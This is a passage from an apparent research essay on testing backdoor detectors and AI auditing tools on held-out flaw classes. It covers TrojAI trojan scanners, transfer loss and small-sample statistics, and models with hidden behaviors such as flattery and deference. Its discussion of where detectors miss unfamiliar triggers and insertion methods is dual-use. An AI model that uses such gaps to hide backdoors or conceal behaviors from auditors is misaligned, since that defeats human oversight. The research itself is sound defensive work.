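These leaks are more serious when AI systems optimize methods against benchmarks, because AI systems can try many more versions than people can. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an Anthropic project that faced this problem in a related field. Its agents invent training methods, rather than auditing methods, to make a model less prone to a failure such as deception or flattery, and try to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours, and the best result is typically chosen from about 150 scored methods. At TrojAI's rate of one submission every 12 hours, 150 submissions would take 75 days.

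The agents also search the web before each attempt, so they could find public information about any benchmark they knew of. For each failure, the researchers therefore kept one benchmark secret from the agents. They left it out of the agents' instructions and used the operating system to block access to its data. Another AI model read the code of each proposed method and rejected any that used benchmark data.

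On the secret benchmarks, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to examine further. They acknowledge that this turned the benchmarks into a validation set, so their final test was a separate audit with simulated conversations of up to five turns. The chosen methods also improved on the untrained model in almost every comparison in that audit. But the secret benchmark for deception still measured deception, so success on it showed that a method worked under a new measurement, not that it worked against a new kind of failure.

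### One sealed class or a rotation

A class that researchers use only once gives them just one clean result. Leave-one-class-out rotation gets more results from the same supply of flaws. With five classes, researchers build a detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each class has been held out. Suppose the five AUCs are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.60. The average is 0.85, but researchers can see from the 0.60 that the detector has a serious weakness. If they had sealed one class at random and developed on the other four, they would have had a four in five chance of missing it.

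The drawback of a rotation is that it keeps the held-out class unseen only if the entire development process starts over each round. Retraining a detector without color filters is easy, but its designers may have chosen its features because they knew that filters were among the classes, and they can't forget this. A rotation can therefore overstate how well a method will do on a class its designers have never thought about. Every class also influences a setting such as a threshold if researchers choose it by its average result over the five rounds. They should instead choose the settings for each round using only its four development classes, for example with a smaller rotation among those four.

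TrojAI had part of what is needed to rotate the withheld class. For official results, a container had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of models, so the testers could rebuild it without its authors. AI agents might make it possible to repeat the design work too, because researchers can delete an agent's notes and start again with a different class withheld, which they can't do with a human team. This would work only if the underlying language model had not learned about the withheld class from its training data.

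A rotation can guide development by showing which kinds of flaw a method handles badly, and a sealed class can then provide the final test. Researchers with only three or four classes may not have enough for both. In that case, a rotation is the better choice for a detector that a program builds automatically, and a sealed class is better for an investigator agent whose tools people have adjusted by hand.

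A team has to stop using a held-out class as a final test as soon as it changes, chooses or abandons a method because of a score on that class. Another team that has learned nothing about the class can still use it as a final test. Once somebody publishes the class's description or examples, it becomes a development class for everyone who builds a method afterwards. NIST released the test and holdout models of TrojAI's first round when it announced the results and prepared the second round. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) now has a public link to the 144 holdout models of Round 10.

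Flaw classes are harder to replace than instances. The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge could produce a new set of networks in five days because they only had to draw new triggers and labels from the same distribution. Replacing a class requires somebody to think of a different kind of flaw, and the organizers got their new class by having entrants compete to invent one. In a reply to rmb8 (2022) in *Full dataset release after competition close*, they promised to publish the answers after the competition and said they might follow up with a second dataset of trojans that were harder to detect.

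## Measuring how much detection is lost on a new class

Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on familiar kinds of flaw and 65% accurate on a held-out class. The drop of 30 points has two possible explanations: the new flaws may be harder for any detector to find, or the builders may have tuned this one too narrowly. Researchers can separate the two with three measurements:

- A: accuracy on new instances of the development classes
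- B: accuracy on the held-out class
- C: accuracy on the held-out class by the same kind of detector, built with examples of that class

The raw drop then splits into two parts:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

A − C is the difficulty of the new class, or how much accuracy a detector loses on it even with examples to learn from. C − B is the transfer loss, the accuracy lost only because the builders had no examples.

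If C is 93% in the case above, the difficulty is 2 points and the transfer loss is 28, so the builders could recover most of the drop by adding examples of the new class. If C is 67%, the difficulty is 28 points and the transfer loss is 2, so adding them would barely help and the builders need a better method. Most published tests report only A and B, which are the same in both cases.

To measure C, researchers need enough flawed models to build a second detector and have others left for the test. They should also give both detectors the same number of examples and a similar amount of tuning. If one team refines a patch detector for a year and another builds the comparison detector in an afternoon, C will be too low and the transfer loss will look too small. Researchers should measure B before they start on C, because building the second detector turns the held-out class into a development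 class.

### An example with warped images

In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured both B and C for a trigger that warps an image so slightly that people can hardly notice. Their program builds a scanner from examples of an attack. It takes a few backdoored models, with ten triggered images for each, and separates every image into a clean picture and a trigger. It then records the range of the triggers' features, such as their size and position. The scanner performs trigger inversion on new models and penalizes any candidate trigger outside that range. For one set of polygon triggers, the penalty applied to patches smaller than about 1,030 pixels or larger than about 1,600.

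For filters and warps, the program describes each pixel of the triggered image as a weighted sum of the original pixel and its eight neighbors. A simple color filter needs only the central weight, and the same weights apply across the whole image. A warp moves parts of the image in different directions, so it needs the neighbors' weights too. A scanner built from filters therefore penalizes the weight patterns that would produce a warp.

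The researchers tested three scanners on 20 models with the warping trojan and 20 clean models.

| Scanner built from | Flawed models found | False alarms | Accuracy | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attacks | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 43 points |
| Filter attacks | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 53% | 40 points |
| Warping attacks | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 93% | None, by definition |

The paper reports 19 false alarms for the warping scanner, but its stated accuracy of 93% is possible only if there was one false alarm. The patch scanner classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance.

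The closest available value of A comes from a patch scanner that Cheng and colleagues ran on TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers. It found 233 of 276 models with polygon triggers and raised 28 false alarms on 552 clean models, an accuracy of 91%. Because the test had twice as many clean models as flawed ones, a scanner that classified everything as clean would have scored 67%. Weighting flawed and clean models equally, as in the warping test, gives the patch scanner an accuracy of 90%. The drop from 90% to 50% then consists of a difficulty of −3 points and a transfer loss of 43 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models, but it provides no evidence that warps are harder to find than patches once a scanner has examples.

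C is also an estimate. In two other tests in the same paper, scanners built from warping attacks were 90% and 95% accurate. In a test of 40 models, classifying one more or one fewer model correctly changes the accuracy by 2.5 points.

A transfer loss in points is hard to compare between classes with different values of C. A loss of 10 points is moderate if C is 95%, but it leaves nothing above chance if C is 60%. Researchers can therefore also report the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

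share retained = (B − 0.5) / (C − 0.5)

The patch scanner retained none of it and the filter scanner about 6%.

Overall accuracy can also understate the loss if the new class makes up only a small part of the test. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues built scanners from examples of five kinds of photo filter and reached 93% accuracy. When they left one filter out of the examples, accuracy fell to 87%. If half the test models were clean and each filter accounted for a fifth of the flawed ones, the missing filter made up only 10% of the test. If that filter caused the whole six-point drop, the scanners missed an additional 60% of the models with it.

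### Difficulty without any transfer

A class can be hard to detect even for a detector built for it. TrojAI's researchers found this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Reese and colleagues describe the experiment, which used 40 language models with backdoors that responded to a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed target phrase. For each backdoor, the researchers ran inputs with and without the trigger and recorded the model's activity at the last token. They then took the difference between the average activity for inputs that set off the backdoor and the average for all other inputs. The probe scores a new input by how strongly its activity points in the direction of this difference. It therefore classifies inputs, unlike the BEAGLE scanners, which classify whole models.

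The researchers tested each probe on the trojan it was built for, using new inputs, so every result is a value of C and involves no transfer. The average AUC was 0.935, using the model's best layer for each trojan. It was 0.998 for trojans whose target phrase always came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 for those whose target phrase could come anywhere after it. No other training setting, such as learning rate or trigger length, was nearly as strongly related to AUC.

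Suppose a team developed a probe on trojans with immediate responses and tested it on the other group, with A = 0.998 and B = 0.865. The transfer loss would be zero because probes built for that second group do no better, even though the drop from A to B would look like a failure to generalize.

Part of the difficulty may come from the labels. The researchers counted a trojan as active only if the target phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so an input that triggered the phrase later counted as inactive even if the probe had correctly detected the trojan. The researchers also chose the best layer by its AUC on the test inputs, which makes both averages slightly too high.

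### Thresholds and AUC on a new class

If researchers choose a detector's threshold after seeing its scores on the held-out class, they measure what the detector could achieve with information an auditor would not have.

A threshold chosen this way can still be useful as an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues compared their scanners with a simpler method, which pastes the recovered triggers directly onto images and checks whether a new model mislabels them. Even with the best possible threshold for each type of attack, the simpler method reached only 58% on warping trojans, compared with 95% for the scanners. Giving the simpler method this advantage supports their conclusion more strongly, but the comparison would have been meaningless if they had given it to their own scanners instead.

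AUC avoids the choice of a threshold, but it can be high when the detector is useless in practice. Suppose flawed models from the development classes score around 0.9 and clean models around 0.1, and the builders set the threshold at 0.5. If every flawed model from the new class scores 0.3, the detector flags none of them, but the AUC is a perfect 1.0 because each one scores above every clean model.

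Something similar happened with ABS, an earlier scanner that Cheng and colleagues used as a baseline. ABS flags a model if the trigger it recovers works on at least 88% of test images. For small-image classifiers with the warping trojan, the recovered triggers worked on 42% of images on average, compared with 20% for clean models. The scores therefore partly separated flawed models from clean ones, but only 5 of the 30 flawed models reached the threshold.

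Scores can be poorly calibrated even on familiar flaws. Reese and colleagues report that a weight-analysis method had an AUC of 0.75 in TrojAI's object-detection round and 0.72 in its last malware-detection round. Its cross-entropy was 0.64 in the object-detection round and 0.97 in the malware round, while a detector that outputs 0.5 for every model scores 0.69. An auditor can therefore have much more reason to trust one detector's probabilities than another's, even when their AUCs are nearly the same.

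For a held-out class, researchers should report the AUC together with the detection rate and the false positive rate at the fixed threshold. A high AUC with a low detection rate suggests that the detector responds to the new flaws but needs recalibration. If both are low, the detector probably needs new features or a different search.

### Clean models have to be new as well

A detector can pass a test on a new flaw class by flagging everything unfamiliar, such as any model trained from a new base model. So the clean models in the test must be new in the same ways as the flawed ones.

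The choice of clean models matters most for detectors that search broadly, because they can find something that works as a trigger in almost any network. When Cheng and colleagues ran their warping scanner on small-image classifiers, the triggers it recovered worked on 94% of images for flawed models and 80% for clean ones. With the threshold for flagging a model set at 88%, one of 30 clean models caused a false alarm. But the clean models' average was only about one standard deviation below the threshold, so a slightly different set of clean models could have caused many more false alarms.

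Searching for more classes also gives a detector more chances to raise false alarms. On the same 552 clean TrojAI models, one scanner raised 28 false alarms when it searched for polygons and 44 when it searched for every trigger type in the round. In a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean models, the scanner missed 9 flawed models and raised 4 false alarms when recovered triggers could range over the middle 70% of the values in the examples. Widening the range to the middle 96% reduced the misses to 5 but increased the false alarms to 10. A wider range may help with unfamiliar triggers, but a test without new clean models would understate the increase in false alarms. False positives are also a problem for introspection adapters, which a later section covers.

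### The number of classes is the sample size

Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 64 times on each of the eight behaviors they did not use for development, for a total of 512 runs per tool. This is a large sample for estimating how well a tool finds those eight behaviors, but a sample of only eight for estimating how well it would find another new behavior.

Behaviors differ greatly in how easy they are to find. The chat-only agent nearly always found the animal-welfare behavior but found deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs. More runs would give more precise estimates of these two rates but would not show the rate for a different behavior.

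Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the standard error for an agent that attempts each of several tasks many times. With flaw classes in place of tasks, their formula becomes:

standard error = √((τ² + w/N) / K)

K is the number of classes, N is the number of runs per class, and τ is the standard deviation of the true detection rates between classes. The term w is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a class's detection rate, and it measures the random variation in single runs. Adding classes shrinks the whole expression, but adding runs per class shrinks only w/N.

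Suppose the average detection rate is 50% and τ is 0.35. The table shows the standard error for different ways of spending 512 runs.

| Classes | Runs per class | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 512 | 1 | 0.02 |

Treating all 512 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.02 for every row. With eight classes, the correct figure is about six times larger, and a rough 95% interval runs from 26% to 74%. Extra runs per class add little precision, because cutting them from 64 to 16 raises the standard error only from 0.125 to 0.128. Researchers could therefore use three quarters of the computing time for new classes instead. Milletarì and Kundu found a similar gap in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, where the standard error was 0.073 but treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025.

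The same reasoning applies to ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores in the same group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 points calculated by treating the questions as independent. The test was therefore about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which for an auditing test would mean reporting the number of flaw classes next to the number of models and runs.

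Clustered standard errors still need a reasonable number of clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks where the true value was known, and found that both ordinary and clustered confidence intervals contained it less often than they should. With 100 independent questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With only eight flaw classes, the interval of 26% to 74% is probably too narrow.

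### What finding every class supports

The usual interval fails completely when a method finds every class. The estimated variation is then zero, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, as Bowyer and colleagues point out for models that answer every question correctly. An exact bound avoids this problem. First, researchers decide what counts as detecting a class, for example success in at least half of the runs. If a share q of all classes is detectable, the chance that K randomly drawn classes are all detectable is q to the power K. The lower 95% bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

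q = 0.05^(1/K)

If a method detects all eight held-out classes, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would detect at least 69% of such classes. If it misses one, the lower bound falls to 53%.

| Classes tested, all found | Share of classes detectable, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 8 | At least 69% |
| 14 | At least 81% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |

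Bowyer and colleagues consider these exact intervals too cautious and prefer Wilson or Bayesian ones. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all values of q as equally likely gives 72% for eight classes, so the choice of method changes little here.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. The patch scanner raised none on 20 clean models, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

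All of these figures depend on the assumption that the classes are independent random draws from the population the researchers want to describe. Milletarì and Kundu state the equivalent assumption for tasks and warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks. Researchers usually choose flaw classes because they are interesting or easy to insert, and a later section examines whether such classes resemble a random sample. Similar classes also provide less information than the same number of independent draws. For example, a method that finds flattery may well find uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers too.

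Transfer loss is easier to estimate than accuracy on new classes, because researchers measure B and C on the same classes. A class that is difficult for one detector is often difficult for the other, and subtracting B from C cancels much of this effect. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for language models that answer the same questions. Suppose B and C each vary between classes with a standard deviation of 0.35 and have a correlation of 0.8. With eight classes, the standard error of the transfer loss is then 0.08. It would be 0.17 if researchers measured B and C on different sets of eight classes.

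### Average and worst-class results

The average detection rate over held-out classes estimates how often a method would find a flaw from a randomly drawn class. An attacker, however, would look for a class that the method misses, so the lowest detection rate in the test is more relevant to this threat.

The average detection rate and the lowest rate can rank tools differently. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in many scenarios. With these summaries, the agent found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs and the animal-welfare behavior in 37. When it could only chat, it found the deference in 17 runs and the animal-welfare behavior in 60. The average over these two behaviors is about 60% with either tool, but the lower rate is 58% with the summaries and 27% with chat alone. Over all 14 behaviors, the chat-only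 agent averaged 35.5%, compared with 30.9% for the agent with summaries.

The worst-class figure is also more sensitive to chance. Suppose a detector finds 80% of flawed models in each of eight classes, and researchers test it on ten models per class. There is a 64% chance that at least one class will score 60% or lower, even though all eight are equally easy to detect. The lowest score also tends to fall as a benchmark adds classes, so two worst-class figures are comparable only if they come from the same classes and the same number of models. Researchers can check a suspiciously low score by testing the detector on new instances of that class.

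A class can also score low because its flaws are hard to detect, rather than because the method transfers poorly. If B is 60% and C is 62%, a detector built specifically for that class would hardly do better. Researchers should therefore publish B and C for each class, along with the number of models and runs, so that readers can calculate both the average and the worst case.

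## Detectors tested on trigger types they were not built for

Trigger inversion rests on an assumption about the trigger, which is visible in the formula. Neural Cleanse, the early method that searches for the smallest patch, uses a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a pattern t of replacement colors. Together they change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

A pixel keeps its color where m is 0 and takes the pattern's color where m is 1. For each label, an optimizer then tries to

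minimize over m and t: average loss(f(x′), label) + λ × (sum of m)

Here f is the target model, and the loss is small when f assigns the chosen label to the changed images. The second term is a size penalty that adds λ for every pixel the mask covers.

Suppose the images have 32 × 32 pixels, λ is 0.01, and the model normally gives the chosen label a probability of 0.001. An empty mask then has an objective value of 6.9, all of it loss. A 5 × 5 patch that sets off a backdoor every time has a value of 0.25. A trigger that covers all 1,024 pixels has a value of 10.24 even if it works perfectly, so minimizing the objective favors the empty mask over that trigger.

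The auditor can't drop the penalty, because with a full mask the optimizer could replace every image with a picture of a stop sign, which a clean model would correctly label as one. The search can distinguish flawed models from clean ones only because it favors small changes. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) points out that the penalty reduces the number of changed pixels but doesn't keep them together. The search can therefore find a trigger made of a few scattered dots, but not one that filters the whole picture.

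The formula for x′ also does not cover filters and warps. The pattern t is the same for every image, but a filter computes each new color from the old one, and a warp moves existing pixels. A partly transparent mask can imitate a simple tint, but no choice of m and t produces a warp. This is consistent with the BEAGLE result, in which a scanner built from patch attacks detected none of 20 models that had a warping trigger.

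The formula also assumes that the trigger sends every image to one label. Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on digit classifiers in which a patch raised each label by one, so that a 3 was labeled a 4. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.51 on these classifiers, compared with 0.92 when the patch led to a single label.

Some newer methods search more widely. UNICORN, by Reese and colleagues, optimizes a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern, so it can also look for other triggers, such as those in an image's frequencies. Across eight kinds of attack, the triggers it recovered worked on an average of 95.6% of images. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) instead define a separate search space for each type of trigger, such as patches, blended patterns, filters and warps. Their program starts from a random trigger and keeps changing it, mostly accepting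 changes that make the trigger work on more images. They assume that the defender knows the general types of trigger but not the details of any attack. A held-out class for this tool would have to be a trigger type that none of its search spaces cover.

The text version of trigger inversion looks for a short string:

minimize over words w₁, …, wₖ: average loss(f(text with w₁ … wₖ inserted), label)

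DBS, a TrojAI method, represents each unknown trigger word as a weighted sum of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary (30,522 for one common model). The weight must end up on a single token for the result to be a word. Forcing this from the start leaves the optimizer stuck on poor candidates, so DBS begins with broad mixtures and gradually shifts the weight onto one token.

The small number of words plays the same role as the size penalty for images. If the trigger is a grammatical construction or a topic, there may be no fixed string to find. PICCOLO, the TrojAI method that represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, is somewhat more flexible because it doesn't need the exact trigger. It tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of the likely trigger words. According to Reese and colleagues, it reached an AUC of around 0.9 on TrojAI's models and on two "dynamic"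 attacks. But TrojAI's text triggers were words and phrases, and the program did not explore a textual equivalent of a filter over the whole image.

### TrojAI's detectors on one another's rounds

TrojAI's test team ran the detectors submitted to three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three rounds, to see whether teams had specialized their detectors for one round. Many detectors did badly even on the round they were submitted to. The table shows results for the stronger teams: one from Purdue and Rutgers, one led by the research institute SRI, and one from ARM and the University of California, San Diego (UCSD).

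| Round of submission | Team | Own round | Other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue-Rutgers | Good | Slight transfer to December, poor on February |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight transfer to both |
| December 2020 | ARM-UCSD | Good | Poor on both |
| December 2020 | SRI | Slightly worse than ARM-UCSD | Slightly better than ARM-UCSD on both |
| December 2020 | Purdue-Rutgers | Good | Several good on August, none good on February |
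| February 2021 | SRI | Good | Poor transfer to both |
| February 2021 | Purdue-Rutgers | Good | Some good on August and fair on December |

The Purdue-Rutgers team's detectors worked on more rounds as the program went on, which Reese and colleagues regard as a success, but the improvement was mostly on older rounds. By February 2021, the teams could develop detectors on the published models from August and December, so those rounds were no longer held out. Only a later round tests a detector on models its builders could not have seen. No team's detectors transferred well to later rounds, and the Purdue-Rutgers detectors from December failed on February's models, even though several of them still worked on August's.

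When teams built trigger-inversion detectors for each round, Purdue's best AUCs were 0.91 in August, 0.92 in December and 0.90 in February, and SRI's were 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93. Since C (defined in the previous section) stayed about the same, most of the drop between rounds was transfer loss rather than the result of later rounds being harder.

New triggers did not necessarily cause this loss. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) describes December's models as similar to August's except for adversarial training, which makes a network resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Without it, clean networks often have "natural triggers", ordinary features that can push an image from one label to another. These caused many false alarms in August, and the Purdue team built Ex-Ray to filter out these false alarms by checking whether a recovered trigger contains just the features that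 normally distinguish the two labels. A detector adjusted to August's clean models may therefore do badly in December because the clean models have changed, even if the triggers look the same. In February, a model could also have two triggers.

The study also measured performance by cross-entropy, which penalizes poor calibration, so some of the detectors that failed may have needed only recalibration. The published comparison does not include the AUCs needed to check this.

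The same team checked for ordinary overfitting by running February's detectors on that round's training, test and holdout models. The Purdue-Rutgers team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and badly on the other two sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on those two sets, and it met the round's target. SRI's last submission showed the same pattern. Scores were not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams had not overfitted to the test models through repeated submissions.

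Detectors could therefore pass on new instances and still fail on the next round. In their lessons from the program, Reese and colleagues write that detectors easily overfit to the training data "or even to specific round characteristics". The many detectors they analyzed were not very sensitive to model architecture or source dataset, but were highly sensitive to learning rate, length of training, model accuracy, noise and the characteristics of the trigger. They take this as evidence that teams put much of their effort into tuning for one round at a time.

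The two rounds on object detection (locating objects in a scene) show what this tuning can look like. In August 2022, 70 detectors from ten teams had an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. In February 2023, ten detectors met the same standard, all from one team. The earlier round used two model architectures and one dataset, which favored meta-classifiers, while the later round used several architectures and datasets. The later round also tested new submissions, so the drop reflects that round's greater difficulty as well as poor transfer.

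The team that succeeded in February 2023 used ODSCAN, a form of trigger inversion that restricts its search to polygons. Its developers reasoned that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily apply a filter to a whole street. The restriction made the search faster and more precise, and the detector reached an AUC of 0.93. But the restriction also excludes triggers that spread over the whole image, so it would hurt detection in a round with filters.

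### Earlier tests on unfamiliar triggers

Studies from 2019 and 2020 gave a more encouraging picture, mostly with small image classifiers. Xu and colleagues trained their meta-classifier on 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 with trojans. They drew the triggers from a formula that extends the one for trigger inversion:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

The new term α is the trigger's transparency. For images, about 80% of the triggers were squares of at most 5 × 5 pixels, and the rest were faint patterns over the whole picture. The researchers poisoned every shadow model's training data so that the trigger led to a single label. They then tested the meta-classifier on flaws that each differed from these in one respect.

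| What changed | AUC, handwritten digits | AUC, small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: small patch, one label, poisoned data | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Trigger shape: apple, heart, corners, diagonal or watermark | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Behavior: each label changes to the next | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Insertion method: altered weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Insertion method: trojan that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model | 0.99 | 0.93 |

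Performance hardly fell, and on the photographs it was usually better than on the familiar patches. The inactive trojan is especially good evidence because, as Xu and colleagues note, other researchers invented it after the meta-classifier's first version, so nobody could have designed the method with that attack in mind.

The researchers also held out each of six model architectures in turn on a dog-versus-cat classification task, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.90. They did not report the AUC for a meta-classifier trained on the held-out architecture, so the transfer loss is unknown.

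The new trigger shapes in the table all fit the formula that generated the training triggers. A heart, for example, is just another value of m. The test therefore held out shapes, sizes and behaviors, but not a trigger that works in a different way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not cover every trojan and suggest adding new types to it when they appear. That would improve the detector, but each added type would become a development class and could no longer serve as a held-out one.

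Kolouri and colleagues used a similar method. Their "litmus patterns" are images optimized together with a classifier, which uses a network's outputs on them to predict whether it has a backdoor. They designed 20 small triggers and used ten to make the flawed networks for training and the other ten for testing. For one set of photographs, they had 500 clean networks, 400 flawed ones with the first group of triggers and 100 with the second. The AUC was close to 1 on two datasets, and on two others it was 0.96 (traffic signs) and 0.94 (a larger collection of photographs). All 20 triggers were patches of 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels, so this was a test on new instances of a familiar class.

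Edraki and colleagues tested both methods on triggers outside the formula. They built a dataset of 3,460 models, about half of them clean and the rest with triggers drawn from 47 patterns and placed at random positions. They also proposed their own detector, which uses no examples of triggers. It takes some clean images and calculates the smallest change to each that would make the model label it differently. In a model with a trojan, these changes tend to point in similar directions. The detector combines them into one direction, shifts the remaining images that way, and flags the model if it mislabels at least half of them.

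The researchers then trained new flawed models with color filters as triggers, with 12 models for each of several rules for changing the labels. They also tested all three detectors on models trained with added noise and on models from two TrojAI rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Detector | Original dataset | Filter triggers | Training with noise | TrojAI, August 2020 | TrojAI, December 2020 |
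|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edraki and colleagues | 98.7 | 96.9 | 84.6 | 73.0 | 61.1 |
| Meta-classifier | 92.5 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 49.0 | 46.6 |
| Litmus patterns | 68.6 | 62.9 | 60.9 | 54.0 | 53.4 |

The meta-classifier lost 31 points on filters, but almost nothing on hearts and apples in the earlier study. It seems to have generalized only to triggers that roughly fit its formula. The comparison is limited because the two studies used different models and measures, and because Edraki and colleagues gave the meta-classifier access to the networks' internals. Without that access, its accuracy on the original dataset was only 64%.

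The litmus patterns lost just 6 points on filters, but their result on the original dataset was already weak. Edraki and colleagues attribute that weak result to the dataset's mixture of model architectures. When they tested the litmus patterns on one of Kolouri and colleagues' own datasets, accuracy was 96.5%. In this case, moving to a different collection of models lowered accuracy more than changing the trigger type did.

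Edraki and colleagues' detector lost only 2 points on filters, less than the reported margin of error of 3.8 points. It relies on the shape of the boundaries between labels, which a filter apparently changes in much the same way as a patch. It did worst on December's adversarially trained models, falling from 98.7% to 61.1%. It had already dropped to 73.0% on August's models, so the remaining 12 points are a better estimate of the effect of adversarial training. Adversarial training also changes the boundaries between labels, and the researchers had only five images per label, which they considered too few to find the right direction.

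A detector can thus handle a new trigger but fail when the model is trained in a new way. Another TrojAI detector, built by SRI, kept working in new environments where its signal remained the same. It was designed for simulated agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava, some of which had learned to walk into the lava when they saw a trigger. The detector measures how small changes in what an agent sees would affect its choices. Even when no trigger is present, clean agents have a strong aversion to lava that the flawed ones lack. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 in the first set of environments and 0.98 in a new, randomized set, without further tuning. In both sets, the flawed behavior was walking into lava. The detector might miss a trojan that made agents stop moving, because their aversion to lava could remain intact.

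A new trigger type is not always harder to detect. TrojAI's image round of September 2022 included both polygon and filter triggers. Across 96 detectors from six teams, accuracy on flawed models was more than 20% lower when the models had no whole-image filter trigger. Filters are difficult for a search that penalizes each changed pixel, but they may be easier for other detectors because they affect so much of the image. Teams had training models with both types, so this result reflects a difference in difficulty and doesn't show how a detector built only from polygons would do on filters.

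### Scanners for language models

Backdoor scanners for large language models depend on assumptions in the same way. BAIT, the most successful TrojAI scanner for these models, looks for the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, rather than for the trigger. If a model has been trained to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest very likely, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model gives one continuation unusually high probability.

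Reese and colleagues tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. Some triggers were random sentences, and others were pairs of phrases that worked only when one was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the response together. On a revised version of a TrojAI round, BAIT scored 1.00 on its first submission without further tuning, although the round's test set had only 12 models.

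A new trigger type may make no difference to BAIT, as long as the response is a fixed text. A new kind of response is a bigger problem. TrojAI's models that advertised fictional products often used wording that had not appeared in training, so BAIT has no single sentence to recover word by word.

A familiar trigger and response can also become hard to detect if the backdoor works less reliably. TrojAI's researchers tested this with models that the program had rejected because their triggers failed too often. In a 2023 round on question answering, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC on these weaker backdoors. In the 2024 round on large language models, the researchers tested the best detector from each of four teams on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. All four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official test, but their results on these models varied widely,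 and the worst was no better than chance. Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but the results show that a perfect score on the official test did not guarantee success on weaker versions of the same flaw.

Another kind of scanner examines only adapters, which people often download to customize a language model. The most common kind is LoRA, which stores changes to the model as pairs of small matrices whose width is called the rank. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a classifier trained on clean and backdoored adapters. When trained on LoRA adapters, it was over 99% accurate on three variants (QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA) without further training. It transferred less well to AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. The researchers suspect that this adjustment leaves a different pattern in the weights. A classifier trained on adapters of rank 256 also transferred better to some ranks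 than to others.

Using four attacks, the researchers also trained classifiers on some and tested them on others. They detected unknown attacks after averaging the parameters of three classifiers trained on the same dataset. This is the most direct evidence here that a language-model scanner can recognize backdoors from an attack it was not trained on. The evidence is weaker if the researchers decided to average the classifiers after seeing results on the unknown attacks.

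Triggers such as a topic, a style of argument or the course of a conversation are a harder case. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because attackers can use abstract concepts or conversational context as triggers. They base this on the size of the search problem. TrojAI's own language rounds used fixed strings, so they did not test such triggers. A direct test would keep the response and the insertion method the same and change only the trigger, from a phrase to a topic. BAIT should lose little accuracy, while a scanner that searches for a short string should lose nearly all of its accuracy unless a few words can have the same effect as the topic.

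## Auditing tools tested on flaws inserted in a different way

Researchers can use different methods to insert the same hidden behavior, with the same trigger, into two copies of a model. The copies may behave alike, but each method leaves its own traces, and an auditing tool may rely on those traces instead of the flaw.

A simple example is the data error that made AuditBench's first KTO models invent the user's replies. On a small set of test prompts, the worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of its responses, and in 0.6% after the team corrected the data and retrained it. A tool that looked for invented replies would have recognized the first version easily and the second hardly ever, although both had the same hidden behavior.

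### What transcripts and documents leave behind

Every AuditBench model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. For transcript training, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed another language model to act as PRISM-4 with the hidden behavior. They collected 3,000 conversations, which demonstrate the behavior without describing it and include some borderline cases where it should not appear. They then added 3,000 ordinary conversations and trained the target model to reproduce only the assistant's side of all 6,000.

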